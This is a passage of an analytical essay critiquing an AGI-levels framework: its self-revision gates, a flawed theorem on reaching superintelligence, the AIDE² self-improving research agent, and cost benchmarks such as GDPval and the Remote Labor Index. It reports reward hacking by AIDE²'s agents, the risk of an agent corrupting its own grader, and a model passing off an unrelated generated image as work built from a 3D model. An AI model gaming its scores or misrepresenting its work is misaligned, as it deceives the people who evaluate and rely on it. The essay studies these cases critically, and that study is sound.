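The composite index would also collapse, because self-revision is one of its axes. A system with nothing left to improve earns no new credit for self-revision, and its score on that axis falls to zero once its old changes drop out of the reporting window. Even though its work was as good as ever, the system would then fail the maintenance closure test too, which requires it to keep most of its index.

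Chojecki suggests also reporting progress on a scale without a ceiling, such as −log(1 − C). On this scale, going from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as much as going from 0.98 to 0.99, because both halve the distance to a perfect score. This solves the mathematical problem, but telling 0.999 from 0.9995 would still take thousands of tasks, and a professional's clients would rarely notice the difference.

A better gate would test whether a system can improve when it has room to. Evaluators could give the system a kind of work that didn't exist when it was built, such as applying a new tax code, and measure how long it takes to return to professional parity and what that costs. A system with no room left to improve on existing work could still pass this test, as could a tax adviser who keeps up with the rules.

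### The theorem that AAI-3 leads to superintelligence

Chojecki offers a proof that a "baby AGI" at AAI-3 will become a full AGI and then a superintelligence (AAI-5) after spending a finite amount of resources. At AAI-5, a system must beat teams of human experts by a statistically clear margin in every family, among other conditions. The proof rests on six assumptions:

1. κ keeps growing. If κ̄ is κ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, then dκ̄/dR ≥ a(1 − κ̄)^β for all later resources, where a is positive and β is between 0 and 1.
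2. The system spends resources at or above some minimum rate.
3. Every axis below its next threshold rises by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources.
4. The system keeps passing both closure tests.
5. It keeps adding tools and making useful changes to itself.
6. In every family where its lead over the experts is still too small, the lead grows by at least a fixed amount per unit.

The theorem's conclusion follows mainly from its third and sixth assumptions. If planning stands at 0.70, the threshold is 0.90, and the axis rises by at least 0.01 per unit, planning will reach the threshold within 20 units. The same is true of anything that keeps rising at a minimum rate towards a fixed level, and it has little to do with AI. People disagree about whether a system would keep rising on every axis, and the theorem assumes that it would.

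The third assumption can fail even for a system that is improving at everything. For example, if its solo work improves faster than its teamwork, its coordination premium can shrink, which lowers its sociality score.

The first assumption can't be true at all, for the same reason that a finished system fails the κ gate:

1. The right-hand side of the inequality is positive whenever κ̄ is below 1, so κ̄ never falls.
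2. κ̄ rises and falls with κ, so κ never drops below its starting value κ₀, which is positive for a system at AAI-3.
3. The index therefore rises by at least κ₀ for every unit of resources.
4. If it starts at C₀, it must reach 1 after at most (1 − C₀) / κ₀ units. With C₀ at 0.70 and κ₀ at 0.012, that is 25 units.
5. The index can't go above 1, so the inequality can't hold for all later resources.

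Solving the inequality leads to the same conclusion. It shows that κ̄ would have to reach 1 after at most (1 − κ̄₀)^(1−β) / (a(1 − β)) units, where κ̄₀ is its starting value. If κ̄₀ is 0.36, β is 0.5 and a is 0.1, the bound is 16 units. But κ̄ equals 1 only when κ is infinite, which is impossible because no system gains an infinite amount from one more dollar.

The theorem is therefore valid but empty, because no system can satisfy all its assumptions.

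Chojecki himself supplies most of what a repair needs, under the name "escape velocity". Let g(C) be −log(1 − C), and suppose that g rises by at least v per unit until the index reaches a target of 1 − ε. The resources this takes are then at most

(g(1 − ε) − g(C₀)) / v

If a system starts at 0.79, the target is 0.95 and v is 0.05, the system needs at most 29 units to reach the target. This version is consistent because growth has to last only until then.

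It doesn't show that the system would pass the gates, though. With the weights in the table, software with a perfect score on every other axis and only 0.61 on memory also has an index of 0.95. A full repair would need to include the assumptions that every axis and every lead over the experts keeps growing until it reaches its threshold, and that the system keeps passing the other tests. The theorem could then be used to conclude that the system will become a superintelligence, and to put an upper limit on the cost. It could help turn measured rates into deadlines, but it gives no reason to expect the rates to last, so people who think AI progress will slow down can accept the repaired theorem and still reject its conclusion about any actual system.

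### An agent that rewrites a research agent

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², which they built at the company Weco AI. It improves the harness of an AI research agent without changing the underlying model. The harness includes the code that controls what the model reads and which of its attempts it develops further. Of the four kinds above, this is a revision of tools and workflow, applied to AI research.

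AIDE² has two loops. In the outer loop, one agent proposes a change to a second agent's code. In the inner loop, the second agent works on a set of AI research tasks, such as training a model to do well on some measure. Each task has a fixed dollar budget, so a new version of the agent can't win just by spending more. AIDE² then scores the second agent's solutions on data that the agent never saw, and keeps the change only if the new version beats the best one so far.

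In an eight-day run without human help, AIDE² tried 99 changes and kept seven. The best score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

The seven successes are less impressive than they sound. AIDE² replaces its best version only when a new one scores higher, so the best score can never fall. If all 100 versions had been equally good and their scores had differed only by luck, about four would still have set a new record. Two further runs produced two and four accepted changes, which luck alone could explain.

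The tests on other benchmarks are much better evidence. Srikanth and colleagues tested the version from step 47 and the final version, from step 85, on programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research codebases and weather forecasting. None of these had influenced which changes AIDE² kept. Both versions beat the original on all four, and the final version matched or beat the agent that Weco's staff had built. This is good evidence that the run produced real and fairly general improvements.

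It is weaker evidence that the improvement was sustained. The final version did better than the step-47 version on two of the benchmarks and worse on the other two. AIDE² accepted five of its seven changes by step 47 and the other two in the next 52 steps. The gains might have been running out, but seven accepted changes are too few to tell.

Some of the changes were sensible engineering. The original agent reread the full history of its attempts at every step, while the final version read a short summary. This made its typical prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks, and shorter prompts can allow more attempts within a fixed budget. Another change, a penalty for suspiciously lucky scores, was useless. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule, they found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose.

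The run also reduced reward hacking, in which an agent raises its measured score without achieving what the score should represent. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up small pieces of code, then checked whether the gains persisted inside a full training program. The original agent reward hacked in 55% of 38 cases (about 21) and the final version in 32% (about 12).

The final version of the agent included a patch for a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test case failed. The patch helped, but an agent that can repair its own grading can also corrupt it. Evaluators who use a self-improvement gate should keep the scoring where the system can't access it.

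AIDE² was only partly recursive, because the agent in its outer loop, which Weco's staff had built, improved another agent but didn't change during the main run.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test, putting the step-47 version in the outer loop to see whether it was better at making improvements than the staff-built agent that had produced it. Each did three 50-step runs from the same starting point. The average final score was 0.780 for the step-47 version and 0.782 for the staff-built agent. The step-47 version got close to its final score after about 20 steps, while the staff-built agent took about 40, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive. More runs would have cost too much. The experiment therefore shows that an AI system can improve a research agent, but not that its improvements speed up later improvements.

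AIDE² is also a useful test of Chojecki's measures. If evaluators counted both agents as one system and used the scores from the main run, the total gain would be 0.075 and the autonomy factor would be 1. With Z at 0.10 and anchors of 0 and 1, the self-revision score would be 0.75, above the threshold for full AGI. AIDE² wouldn't formally pass, because Chojecki requires separate held-out tasks and an ablation for each change, and Srikanth and colleagues don't know which parts of the final agent produce the gains. Still, the threshold seems too low to distinguish a full AGI if a tool for optimising code could come this close to passing.

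The coefficient κ could also understate improvement. One of Chojecki's two methods for estimating it takes the median of the changes between successive checkpoints. If evaluators had taken a checkpoint after every proposal, 92 of the 99 changes in the best score would have been zero, so the median, and therefore κ, would have been zero. His other method, which fits a slope through all the checkpoints, would have given a positive number. Real research also tends to advance in occasional jumps, so evaluators should use the slope.

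### Whether AI research speeds itself up

AIDE² is one small loop, but the feedback that matters most would run through a whole company or industry. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that greater AI participation alone doesn't demonstrate a sustained loop. Suppose AI does half of a laboratory's research ten times faster than people did, while people do the other half at their old speed. The whole then takes 0.5 + 0.05, or 55%, of the original time, so research is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the AI's half took no time at all, research could only double in speed unless AI also took over some of the people's half.

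Autonomy isn't a good measure of the feedback either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how much of a gain in AI research ability carries over to the next generation of systems. Most of the gain can carry over even when people remain heavily involved, provided they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently. A highly autonomous system can contribute almost nothing if its ideas fail evaluation or nobody can run them safely. If an AI proposes 1,000 experiments a day and the laboratory has enough computers for 20, increasing the proposals to 2,000 won't help much. Chojecki's autonomy factor, which gives more credit when people do less, doesn't capture this.

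*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models when such feedback would become self-sustaining. In these models, that depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. Suppose there is a single loop, in which making AI 10% better raises research output by 3%, and that 3% makes AI another 1.5% better. The elasticities are 0.3 and 0.5, so their product is 0.15. The initial 10% improvement leads to a further 1.5%, then about 0.2%, and the feedback dies out after adding less than 2 percentage points in total. If the product were above 1, each round would add a larger improvement than the last.

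Those numbers are only an illustration. Cunningham and colleagues conclude, from what they call a back-of-the-envelope estimate, that the loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. The estimate shouldn't carry too much weight, but it fits with the ignition test, in which the improved agent was not clearly better at making improvements.

AI can also progress very quickly without such a loop. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for how efficiently programs use it, has been growing about tenfold a year. Their estimate combines yearly growth of 1.5 times in hardware performance, 2.5 times in investment and 3 times in algorithmic efficiency. Much of this growth came from people designing chips and spending money, so dramatic yearly improvement in a company's models doesn't show that the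 models are improving themselves.

Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow from broad capabilities, because AI systems might keep improving on benchmarks of AI research without getting better at other valuable work. This is a problem for the weaker form of Chojecki's gate. If two families are enough, a laboratory could choose writing training code and tuning models, and its system could pass the κ gate without improving at legal or medical work.

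## Delivery at a cost that competes with expert teams

Chojecki requires a full AGI to deliver finished work at a cost competitive with that of expert teams, and to score at least 0.80 on his axis for economic throughput. A system that matched professionals in every field, managed long projects and kept improving would still not qualify if it cost more than the people who already do the work.

### Tasks per dollar

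The raw result on this axis is

(acceptable tasks completed per hour) / (cost per hour in dollars)

If a system completes four acceptable tasks an hour and costs $20 an hour to run, its raw result is 0.2 tasks per dollar, or $5 per task. The hours cancel out, so the axis doesn't measure speed. A system that takes a month to complete a $5 task scores the same as one that takes a minute, though most clients would care about the difference.

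A more serious problem is that the formula counts every task equally. Suppose a battery contains ten routine emails, for which experts charge $10 each, and a market report, for which they charge $2,000. The experts complete all 11 tasks for $2,100, or about $191 per task. A system writes acceptable emails for $1 each and spends $50 on a report that nobody can use. It has spent $60 to complete 10 tasks, or $6 per task. By this formula it is about 32 times as economical as the experts, even though it failed at the task that accounts for $2,000 of their $2,100 fee.

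Evaluators would get a more sensible answer by pricing the whole bundle of work. A client would pay $60 for this system's work and another $2,000 for experts to write the report, so using the system would save only 2%.

### How the anchors define "competitive"

Suppose the upper anchor is an expert team that charges $2,000 per accepted job, or 0.0005 jobs per dollar, and the lower anchor is zero. A score of 0.80 then requires 0.0004 jobs per dollar, or $2,500 per job. A system could cost 25% more than the experts and still pass, which seems a fair reading of "competitive".

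The same arithmetic is harder to defend at AAI-5, where Chojecki requires a score of 0.90 and calls the condition "economic dominance". With these anchors, a superintelligence could meet that condition while charging $2,222 per job, 11% more than the expert team.

The anchors can also make the axis unusable. He suggests a well-tuned single agent as the lower anchor, but for some work such an agent may already be much cheaper than people. Suppose the agent produces an acceptable translation for $1 and a professional charges $100. The lower anchor is then 1 translation per dollar and the upper anchor is 0.01, but his formula only works if the lower anchor is below the upper one. Evaluators could choose a higher upper anchor, such as 2 translations per dollar, but a system that produced translations for $1 each would then score zero, even though that is a hundredth of the professional's price.

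It would be simpler to divide the system's cost by the experts' cost for the same bundle of work, and to publish in advance the highest ratio that counts as competitive. Evaluators would still have to choose which experts to compare the system with, since a freelancer may charge a fraction of what a large agency charges for the same logo.

### The cost of an accepted job

A cheap attempt can lead to an expensive job, because somebody has to check the result and deal with the failures. If an attempt costs a, checking it costs v, and clients accept a share p of the results, the average cost per accepted job is

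(a + v) / p

Suppose an expert team charges $2,000 per accepted job, while an AI attempt costs $100 and an expert's review of it costs $150. If clients accept 10% of the attempts, the AI costs $250 / 0.10, or $2,500 per accepted job. If they accept 50%, it costs $500. The AI matches the expert team's price at an acceptance rate of 12.5%.

This assumes the client can retry until an attempt succeeds. Retrying often won't work, because a system that fails at a job once may fail at it every time. METR found this for about a third of the tasks near GPT-5's time horizon.

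A more cautious client would try the AI once and give the failures to the experts. If 50% of attempts are accepted, this costs $250 plus half of $2,000, or $1,250 per job. If only 10% are accepted, it costs $2,050, slightly more than using the experts alone. Repairing failed attempts can reduce the cost further. If 50 of every 100 attempts fail, and the experts can repair 30 for $600 each but have to redo the other 20, the average cost is $830 per job. The client saves money but still needs the expert team, so the savings don't show that the system can replace the team.

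Liability can outweigh all of this. Suppose one in fifty accepted jobs contains a mistake that the reviewer missed, and each such mistake costs the client $20,000. That adds an average of $400 per job, which raises the AI's cost from $500 to $900. If one job in ten contains such a mistake, the AI costs $2,500 per job, and the experts are cheaper again at $2,000. Experts make expensive mistakes too, so a fair comparison would add the cost of those mistakes to their $2,000.

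### GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides real figures for a calculation like this. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. These are the mainly digital occupations that pay the most in total wages within each sector. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a quote for a buyer of medical equipment or writing up an insurance investigation. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

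Other professionals in the same occupation receive the request with two unlabeled deliverables, one from an expert and one from an AI model, and rank them. The blinding isn't perfect, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two graders agree 71% of the time.

When the benchmark was released, graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

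The tasks are easier than the jobs they come from, so those scores may overstate how close models are to professional parity. They leave out work that requires proprietary software, a lot of unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. They also give the model all the context it needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 had to work out more for itself and performed worse.

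They also estimated costs for four OpenAI models. An expert took 404 minutes per task on average, which cost $361 at median wages, and reviewing a model's deliverable took 109 minutes, which cost $86. The table shows the expert's cost divided by the cost of using the model, so a number above 1 means using the model saves money.

| Model | Graders preferred its work | Nobody checks the work | One attempt, then the expert | Repeated attempts |
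|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o cost the least per attempt, about 7 cents, but it cost almost twice as much as the expert once someone had checked its work and rejected most of it. GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per attempt, which was 474 times cheaper than the expert, but only 1.63 times cheaper after accounting for checking and rejected work.

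Almost all of GPT-5's remaining cost was the reviewer's time. Even if the model were free and the reviewer always preferred its work, the $86 review would limit the saving to a factor of about 4.2. For work like this, cheaper models save very little more unless review also becomes cheaper.

The estimate is strict in one way, because it counts a deliverable as rejected unless the grader preferred it to the expert's. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables, they rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. If that sample was typical, at most 18% of all GPT-5's deliverables were unusable. A client who accepted the rest would pay about $106 per task, and the expert's cost is 3.4 times that.

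In another way it is generous, because it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. The experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's losses as catastrophic. The model saves about $140 per task with repeated attempts. If reviewers missed one catastrophic mistake in every 200 tasks, and each cost $28,000, the saving would disappear.

### The Remote Labor Index

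For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) paid freelancers, mostly on Upwork, for samples of finished projects that clients had bought, including the client's brief, input files, final deliverable and price. They also contacted the creators of other digital work and commissioned a few projects. The index contains 240 projects worth about $144,000 in total, or $600 on average, and half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. One 60-hour project was to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features.

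The index leaves out projects that require physical work, teamwork or conversations with the client, as well as work that evaluators can't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. It therefore leans towards design, video, audio and architecture and, like GDPval, doesn't sample all professional work.

Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether it satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because almost every deliverable failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time.

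The evaluators also spent an average of only 11 minutes on each deliverable. That is enough time to notice a corrupt file, but probably not to find a subtle error in a set of architectural drawings. Mazeika and colleagues expect to need more experienced evaluators and more time as the AI's work becomes more complex. Checking could become more expensive as AI improves, because the remaining mistakes will be harder to see.

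When the index launched, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. These were mostly cheap, making up 1.2% of the total price of all projects. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported completion rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The new tests also gave the agents better software and more time, so the increase is not due to the models alone.

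The published budgets allow a rough estimate of the cost of an accepted project. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a maximum of $30 per project for the early tests. The Center for AI Safety later allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token.

| Model | Maximum spent per project | Projects accepted | Maximum cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $30 | 2.1% | $1,440 |
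| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.3% | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.3% | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% | $950 |

The last column is an upper limit because many runs finished below the maximum, but it excludes the cost of checking. The most capable model could cost more per accepted project than Opus 4.8, and neither clearly beats the freelancers' average of $600. If the accepted projects had average prices, a client who tried Fable 5 once on every project and hired freelancers for the failures would save about $95 per project in freelancers' fees, but could spend up to $150 per project on the model.

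Mazeika and colleagues use their own measure of cost, autoflation. They take the cheapest acceptable option for each project, whether the freelancer or one of the AI agents, and then calculate how much the total price of all the projects falls. They treat a failed attempt as infinitely expensive, so the client hires the freelancer and saves nothing on that project.

But the measure leaves out what the client spends on failed attempts. Suppose freelancers charge $600 for each of ten projects, and an agent that charges $100 per attempt can complete one of them. Autoflation is 8.3%, because the total falls from $6,000 to $5,500. A client who didn't know which project would succeed would have to try the agent on all ten for $1,000, then pay freelancers $5,400 for the other nine. The total would be $6,400, which is 6.7% more than without AI. Autoflation therefore measures what clients could save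 if they knew in advance which jobs to give to the AI.

### Why preference and acceptance can disagree

In February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Much of this gap comes from differences between the tasks. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the index asks for multimedia work, at which AI models are generally weaker. The index's projects also take people about four times as long, but length may matter less. Although models do worse on GDPval's longer tasks, the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the index.

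The evaluators also answer different questions, since someone can prefer one deliverable to another and still find it unacceptable. If an advertising campaign needs ten posters and a video, and the AI's posters are better than the freelancer's but its video doesn't open, a judge might prefer the AI's work overall even though the client couldn't run the campaign. This is more likely in large projects because they have more parts that can go wrong. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, 36% of the AI deliverables were incomplete and 18% had file problems. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

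The opposite can also happen, because people often accept work that isn't their favourite. Roughly half of GPT-5's losses on GDPval were rated "acceptable but subpar". The Remote Labor Index has no category for such work, since a deliverable passes only if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does. But a small café might take a slightly worse logo for $5 rather than pay $200 for a better one. The index may therefore understate how much work AI could win by being cheap.

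Chojecki's axis has the same limitation. It counts every task above the required quality equally and doesn't count work just below it, however cheap.

A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, scores tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The files a model needs are mixed in with irrelevant ones, as they might be in an office, and another AI model grades the answers against a list of facts. The best score in February 2026 was 30%. All three benchmarks give the model one set of instructions and grade one set of outputs, so the client can't clarify or change the request. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would not show that AI can do whole jobs. They expect professionals to spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

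Checking costs so much that using AI to do it is an obvious idea. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The center adjusted the judge to match the human pass rate on earlier models, then tried it on two newer ones. It accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while human evaluators accepted 8.3%. At most 44% of the projects the judge accepted were good enough, so a company that relied on it would send its clients more bad work than good.

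One client, for example, wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made a crude model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that wasn't based on it. To notice this, a judge has to open the model in the right software and inspect it, and using such software is one of the things current agents do worst.

### Whether completed work is getting cheaper

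People who disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper may be talking about different prices. The price per token can fall while the cost of an attempt rises, because a newer model may use many more tokens. The cost of an accepted job can still fall if fewer attempts fail.

The GDPval figures show the last of these patterns. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the cost of an attempt rose about elevenfold, from 7 to 76 cents. But the cost per deliverable that the grader preferred to the expert's fell by two-thirds, from about $680 to $220. The higher price of an attempt hardly mattered, because reviewing an attempt cost more than a hundred times as much as producing it.

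Spending on the AI is significant on the Remote Labor Index. The maximum cost of an accepted project fell from $1,440 with Sonnet 4.5 to $600 with Opus 4.8, then rose to $950 with Fable 5. Part of this spending is on a second agent, which criticises the first agent's work until it accepts the work or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety found that adding the second agent improved the results and made larger budgets more useful.

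These are spending limits, not actual costs, so they don't show whether the newest model is more expensive per accepted project. They do show why a single trend would be misleading. Fable 5 can complete some projects that no earlier model could, so those projects have no earlier AI price to compare with. For a project that Opus 4.8 can complete, a client has little reason to pay for Fable 5.

For the cost gate, evaluators should track the cost of an accepted job at a fixed quality separately for each type of job, because some types will probably pass long before others. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) collected over 60,000 ratings from experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks and found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks at once, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. If so, acceptance rates would rise together, and jobs that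 are quick to check would become competitive first. A client can compare a logo with the brief in a minute, but checking a structural calculation may take nearly as long as doing it.

### Whether price belongs in a definition of intelligence

If a system does a job for $1,500 when experts charge $2,000, it gets the maximum score, with the expert team as the upper anchor and zero as the lower one. If chip prices then double and its cost rises to $3,000, its score falls to 0.67 and it no longer counts as a full AGI. The same happens if chip prices stay the same but wages fall and the experts charge $1,000. In both cases the system is unchanged and does equally good work, so it loses its status as a full AGI without becoming less intelligent.

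If a successful system took enough work from the experts, they might cut their price to $1,000, and the system would then fail the gate. Chojecki's rule that the anchors stay fixed while a leaderboard runs would only delay this. He also tells evaluators to report how sensitive the result is to price changes, which would reveal the problem but not solve it.

Researchers have generally left prices out of their definitions. Fletcher and Vu Khan observe that research definitions of AGI give less weight to profitable products and paid work than companies' definitions do. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, without mentioning resources. But some researchers do include limited resources. Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, so a system that needs unlimited computing power would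 not fit his definition.

It is reasonable for a definition of AGI based on results to limit cost, because a system can do excellent work and still be too expensive to substitute for human labour. A system that spent $10 million on each tax return would be a remarkable demonstration, but no firm could use it in place of an accountant. In a more extreme case, a program that generated every possible document would eventually produce a perfect tax return, which an accountant could then pick out. This isn't intelligence, and the most obvious problem with it is the cost.

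However, this argument only supports a limit on resources. That limit could be generous, and it doesn't have to be close to what experts earn in a particular year. Evaluators could limit computing directly, which would measure the system's efficiency without depending on chip prices. Or they could keep the comparison with experts but date it, reporting that a system was "competitive at 2026 prices". Later changes in wages or chip prices would then not affect the verdict.

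Giving the economic milestone its own name would also help. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI", which Fletcher and Vu Khan explain through his "Economic Turing Test". An AI agent passes the test for a job if it does the work and the employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Transformative AI arrives when AI can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. Price plausibly belongs in this definition, since employers consider it whenever they hire. If AGI is defined separately, a system could stop being worth its price and still be AGI. Even OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform people at economically valuable work, doesn't mention cost.

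### Cost, adoption, profit and growth

Employers might not use a system that passes the cost gate, even though it could save them money. The law may require a licensed professional to sign the work, or a company may not want to reorganise its departments. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and airplanes took years or decades to spread through the economy because regulations, habits and procedures had to change first.

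AI can also be widely adopted before it competes with expert teams on cost. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market introduction. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday counts towards this figure but isn't replacing a team of experts.

AI use doesn't necessarily reduce spending on people either. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), based on research with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. AI may make more ambitious projects worthwhile, or clients with ambitious projects may be more likely to ask for AI.

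Profit is an equally poor guide to whether a system passes the gate. A company can sell AI services at a loss to win customers, so a system can look cheaper than an expert team while using more resources. Evaluators should therefore count what the system costs to run, not just what its owner charges. A very cheap system might also earn little profit if several companies offer something similar and compete on price, in which case much of the benefit would go to users. Stanford HAI estimates that the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States, the value people get beyond what they pay, had reached $172 billion a year by early 2026. None of that would count towards a profit threshold like the one Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on.

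Even large savings in one profession may do little for economic growth. If accounting makes up 1% of an economy and AI halves its cost, the result is a one-time saving of about 0.5% of the economy's resources. The gain could be smaller if people still do part of the work at their old speed, as in AI research.

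## Whether many gates can yield one verdict

After testing a system on cost, planning, memory and the other conditions, evaluators have about a dozen results to combine into one verdict. They could take an ordinary average, in which strength on one axis offsets an equal weakness on another. They could take a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and then takes a root, so that low scores reduce the result more than they would in an ordinary average. Or they could require the system to pass every gate. Chojecki uses both the geometric mean and the gates, and the two can rank the same systems differently.

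### The composite index

His composite index is a weighted geometric mean:

C = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ)^(1/W)

Each x is an axis score, each w is that axis's weight, and W is the sum of the weights. Self-revision has a weight of 1.5, embodiment 0.5, and every other axis 1. For software, embodiment is omitted, so W is 9.5.

Suppose a piece of software scores exactly the AAI-4 threshold on each of the other nine axes. Its index is

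C = (0.90³ × 0.85² × 0.80² × 0.70 × 0.60^1.5)^(1/9.5) ≈ 0.79

Now compare it with a forgetful system that scores 0.95 on everything except memory, where it scores 0.20:

| Method | Exactly at every threshold | 0.95, but 0.20 on memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighted average | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Composite index | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Index with a penalty for unevenness | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| All nine axis gates | pass | fail |

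The geometric mean shrinks the forgetful system's lead but doesn't remove it. With nine axes, halving one score lowers the index by only 7%. A system with perfect scores on the other eight axes could have a memory score of 0.11 and still match the system that meets every threshold.

The third row uses an optional adjustment from Chojecki, which multiplies the index by the square root of the ratio of the lowest axis score to the median. The forgetful system finally falls behind, though the square root is only a default.

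The main definition of AAI-4 sets no minimum for the index, so the forgetful system fails however high its index is. But the index affects the verdict, because two of the gates use it. κ measures how fast it rises, and the maintenance closure test allows a system to lose up to a fifth of it. If a system starts at 0.95 on every axis and an interface change cuts its planning score to 0.12, it keeps just over 80% of its index and passes the maintenance test. Evaluators would notice the drop in planning only if they checked the planning gate again afterwards.

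Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives a real example of a stable total hiding changes in its parts. When researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions, the average score changed by a median of less than 1 percentage point across 32 comparisons, but scores on individual questions moved up or down by a median of almost 7 points. The gains and losses mostly cancelled out. Evaluators could avoid this problem in the maintenance test by requiring the system to keep 80% of its score on each axis.

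Chojecki's optional version of the gates does set a target for the index, but the target depends on the system's past. A system must rise two "steps" from an earlier milestone. In one of his examples, each step divides the distance to a perfect score by about 2.7, so a system that started at 0.60 would need an index of 0.95, while one that started at 0.30 would need 0.91. If both now score 0.92 and have the same abilities, only the one that started at 0.30 passes.

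### The synthetic table doesn't follow the formula

Chojecki's paper has one numerical example of the index, the table of four imaginary systems. His formula doesn't reproduce any of its four values:

| Imaginary system | Self-revision score | Printed index | Index from the formula | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office script | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Language-model agent | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
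| Self-improving agent | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Orchestrator | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Rounding can't explain the difference, because even if the agent's 0.00 were really 0.005, its index would be at most 0.21. Chojecki describes the axis scores as averages over 100 simulated runs, but averaging can't explain the difference either, because the average of many geometric means can't exceed the geometric mean of the averages. His alternative weights for software give 0.44 and 0.55 for the last two systems, still below the printed values. Two of the printed values match a plain average, which the index is supposed to improve on, and the other two match neither a plain average nor the geometric mean.

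A larger problem is that the index can't distinguish between any of the systems at AAI-0 and AAI-1. Chojecki defines both levels as having no self-revision, and a single zero makes the whole index zero, so a script that copies invoices scores the same as an agent that writes decent software. κ also stays at zero as long as the self-revision score does, however much the agent improves at everything else.

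Anyone who had used the formula on a real system would have noticed this error almost immediately. A spreadsheet is enough to find such errors. Other faults, such as two teams disagreeing about how to score a month-long software project, would probably appear only in a real trial.

### How much compensation to allow

One way to deal with zeros is to replace them with a small positive number. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, does this with the ten-domain scores of Hendrycks and colleagues. He uses a family of averages controlled by a number p:

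AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here each s is a domain score. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, and as p approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean. Setting p to −1 gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. As p goes to negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, so requiring that limit to reach a threshold is the same as setting a gate at that threshold for every domain.

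GPT-5 scores 58% with the ordinary average, 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. (Fourati's 58% differs by a point from the current version of the scores.) All three figures come from the same ten test results, so anyone who quotes one is relying on a judgment about how far a model's knowledge of history should make up for its inability to form new memories.

The 16% also depends heavily on the number that replaces a zero score. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, so its true geometric mean is zero. Fourati replaces the zero with one millionth, but nothing about GPT-5 makes that value more correct than one thousandth, which would have doubled the result to about 32%, or one billionth, which would have halved it to about 8%.

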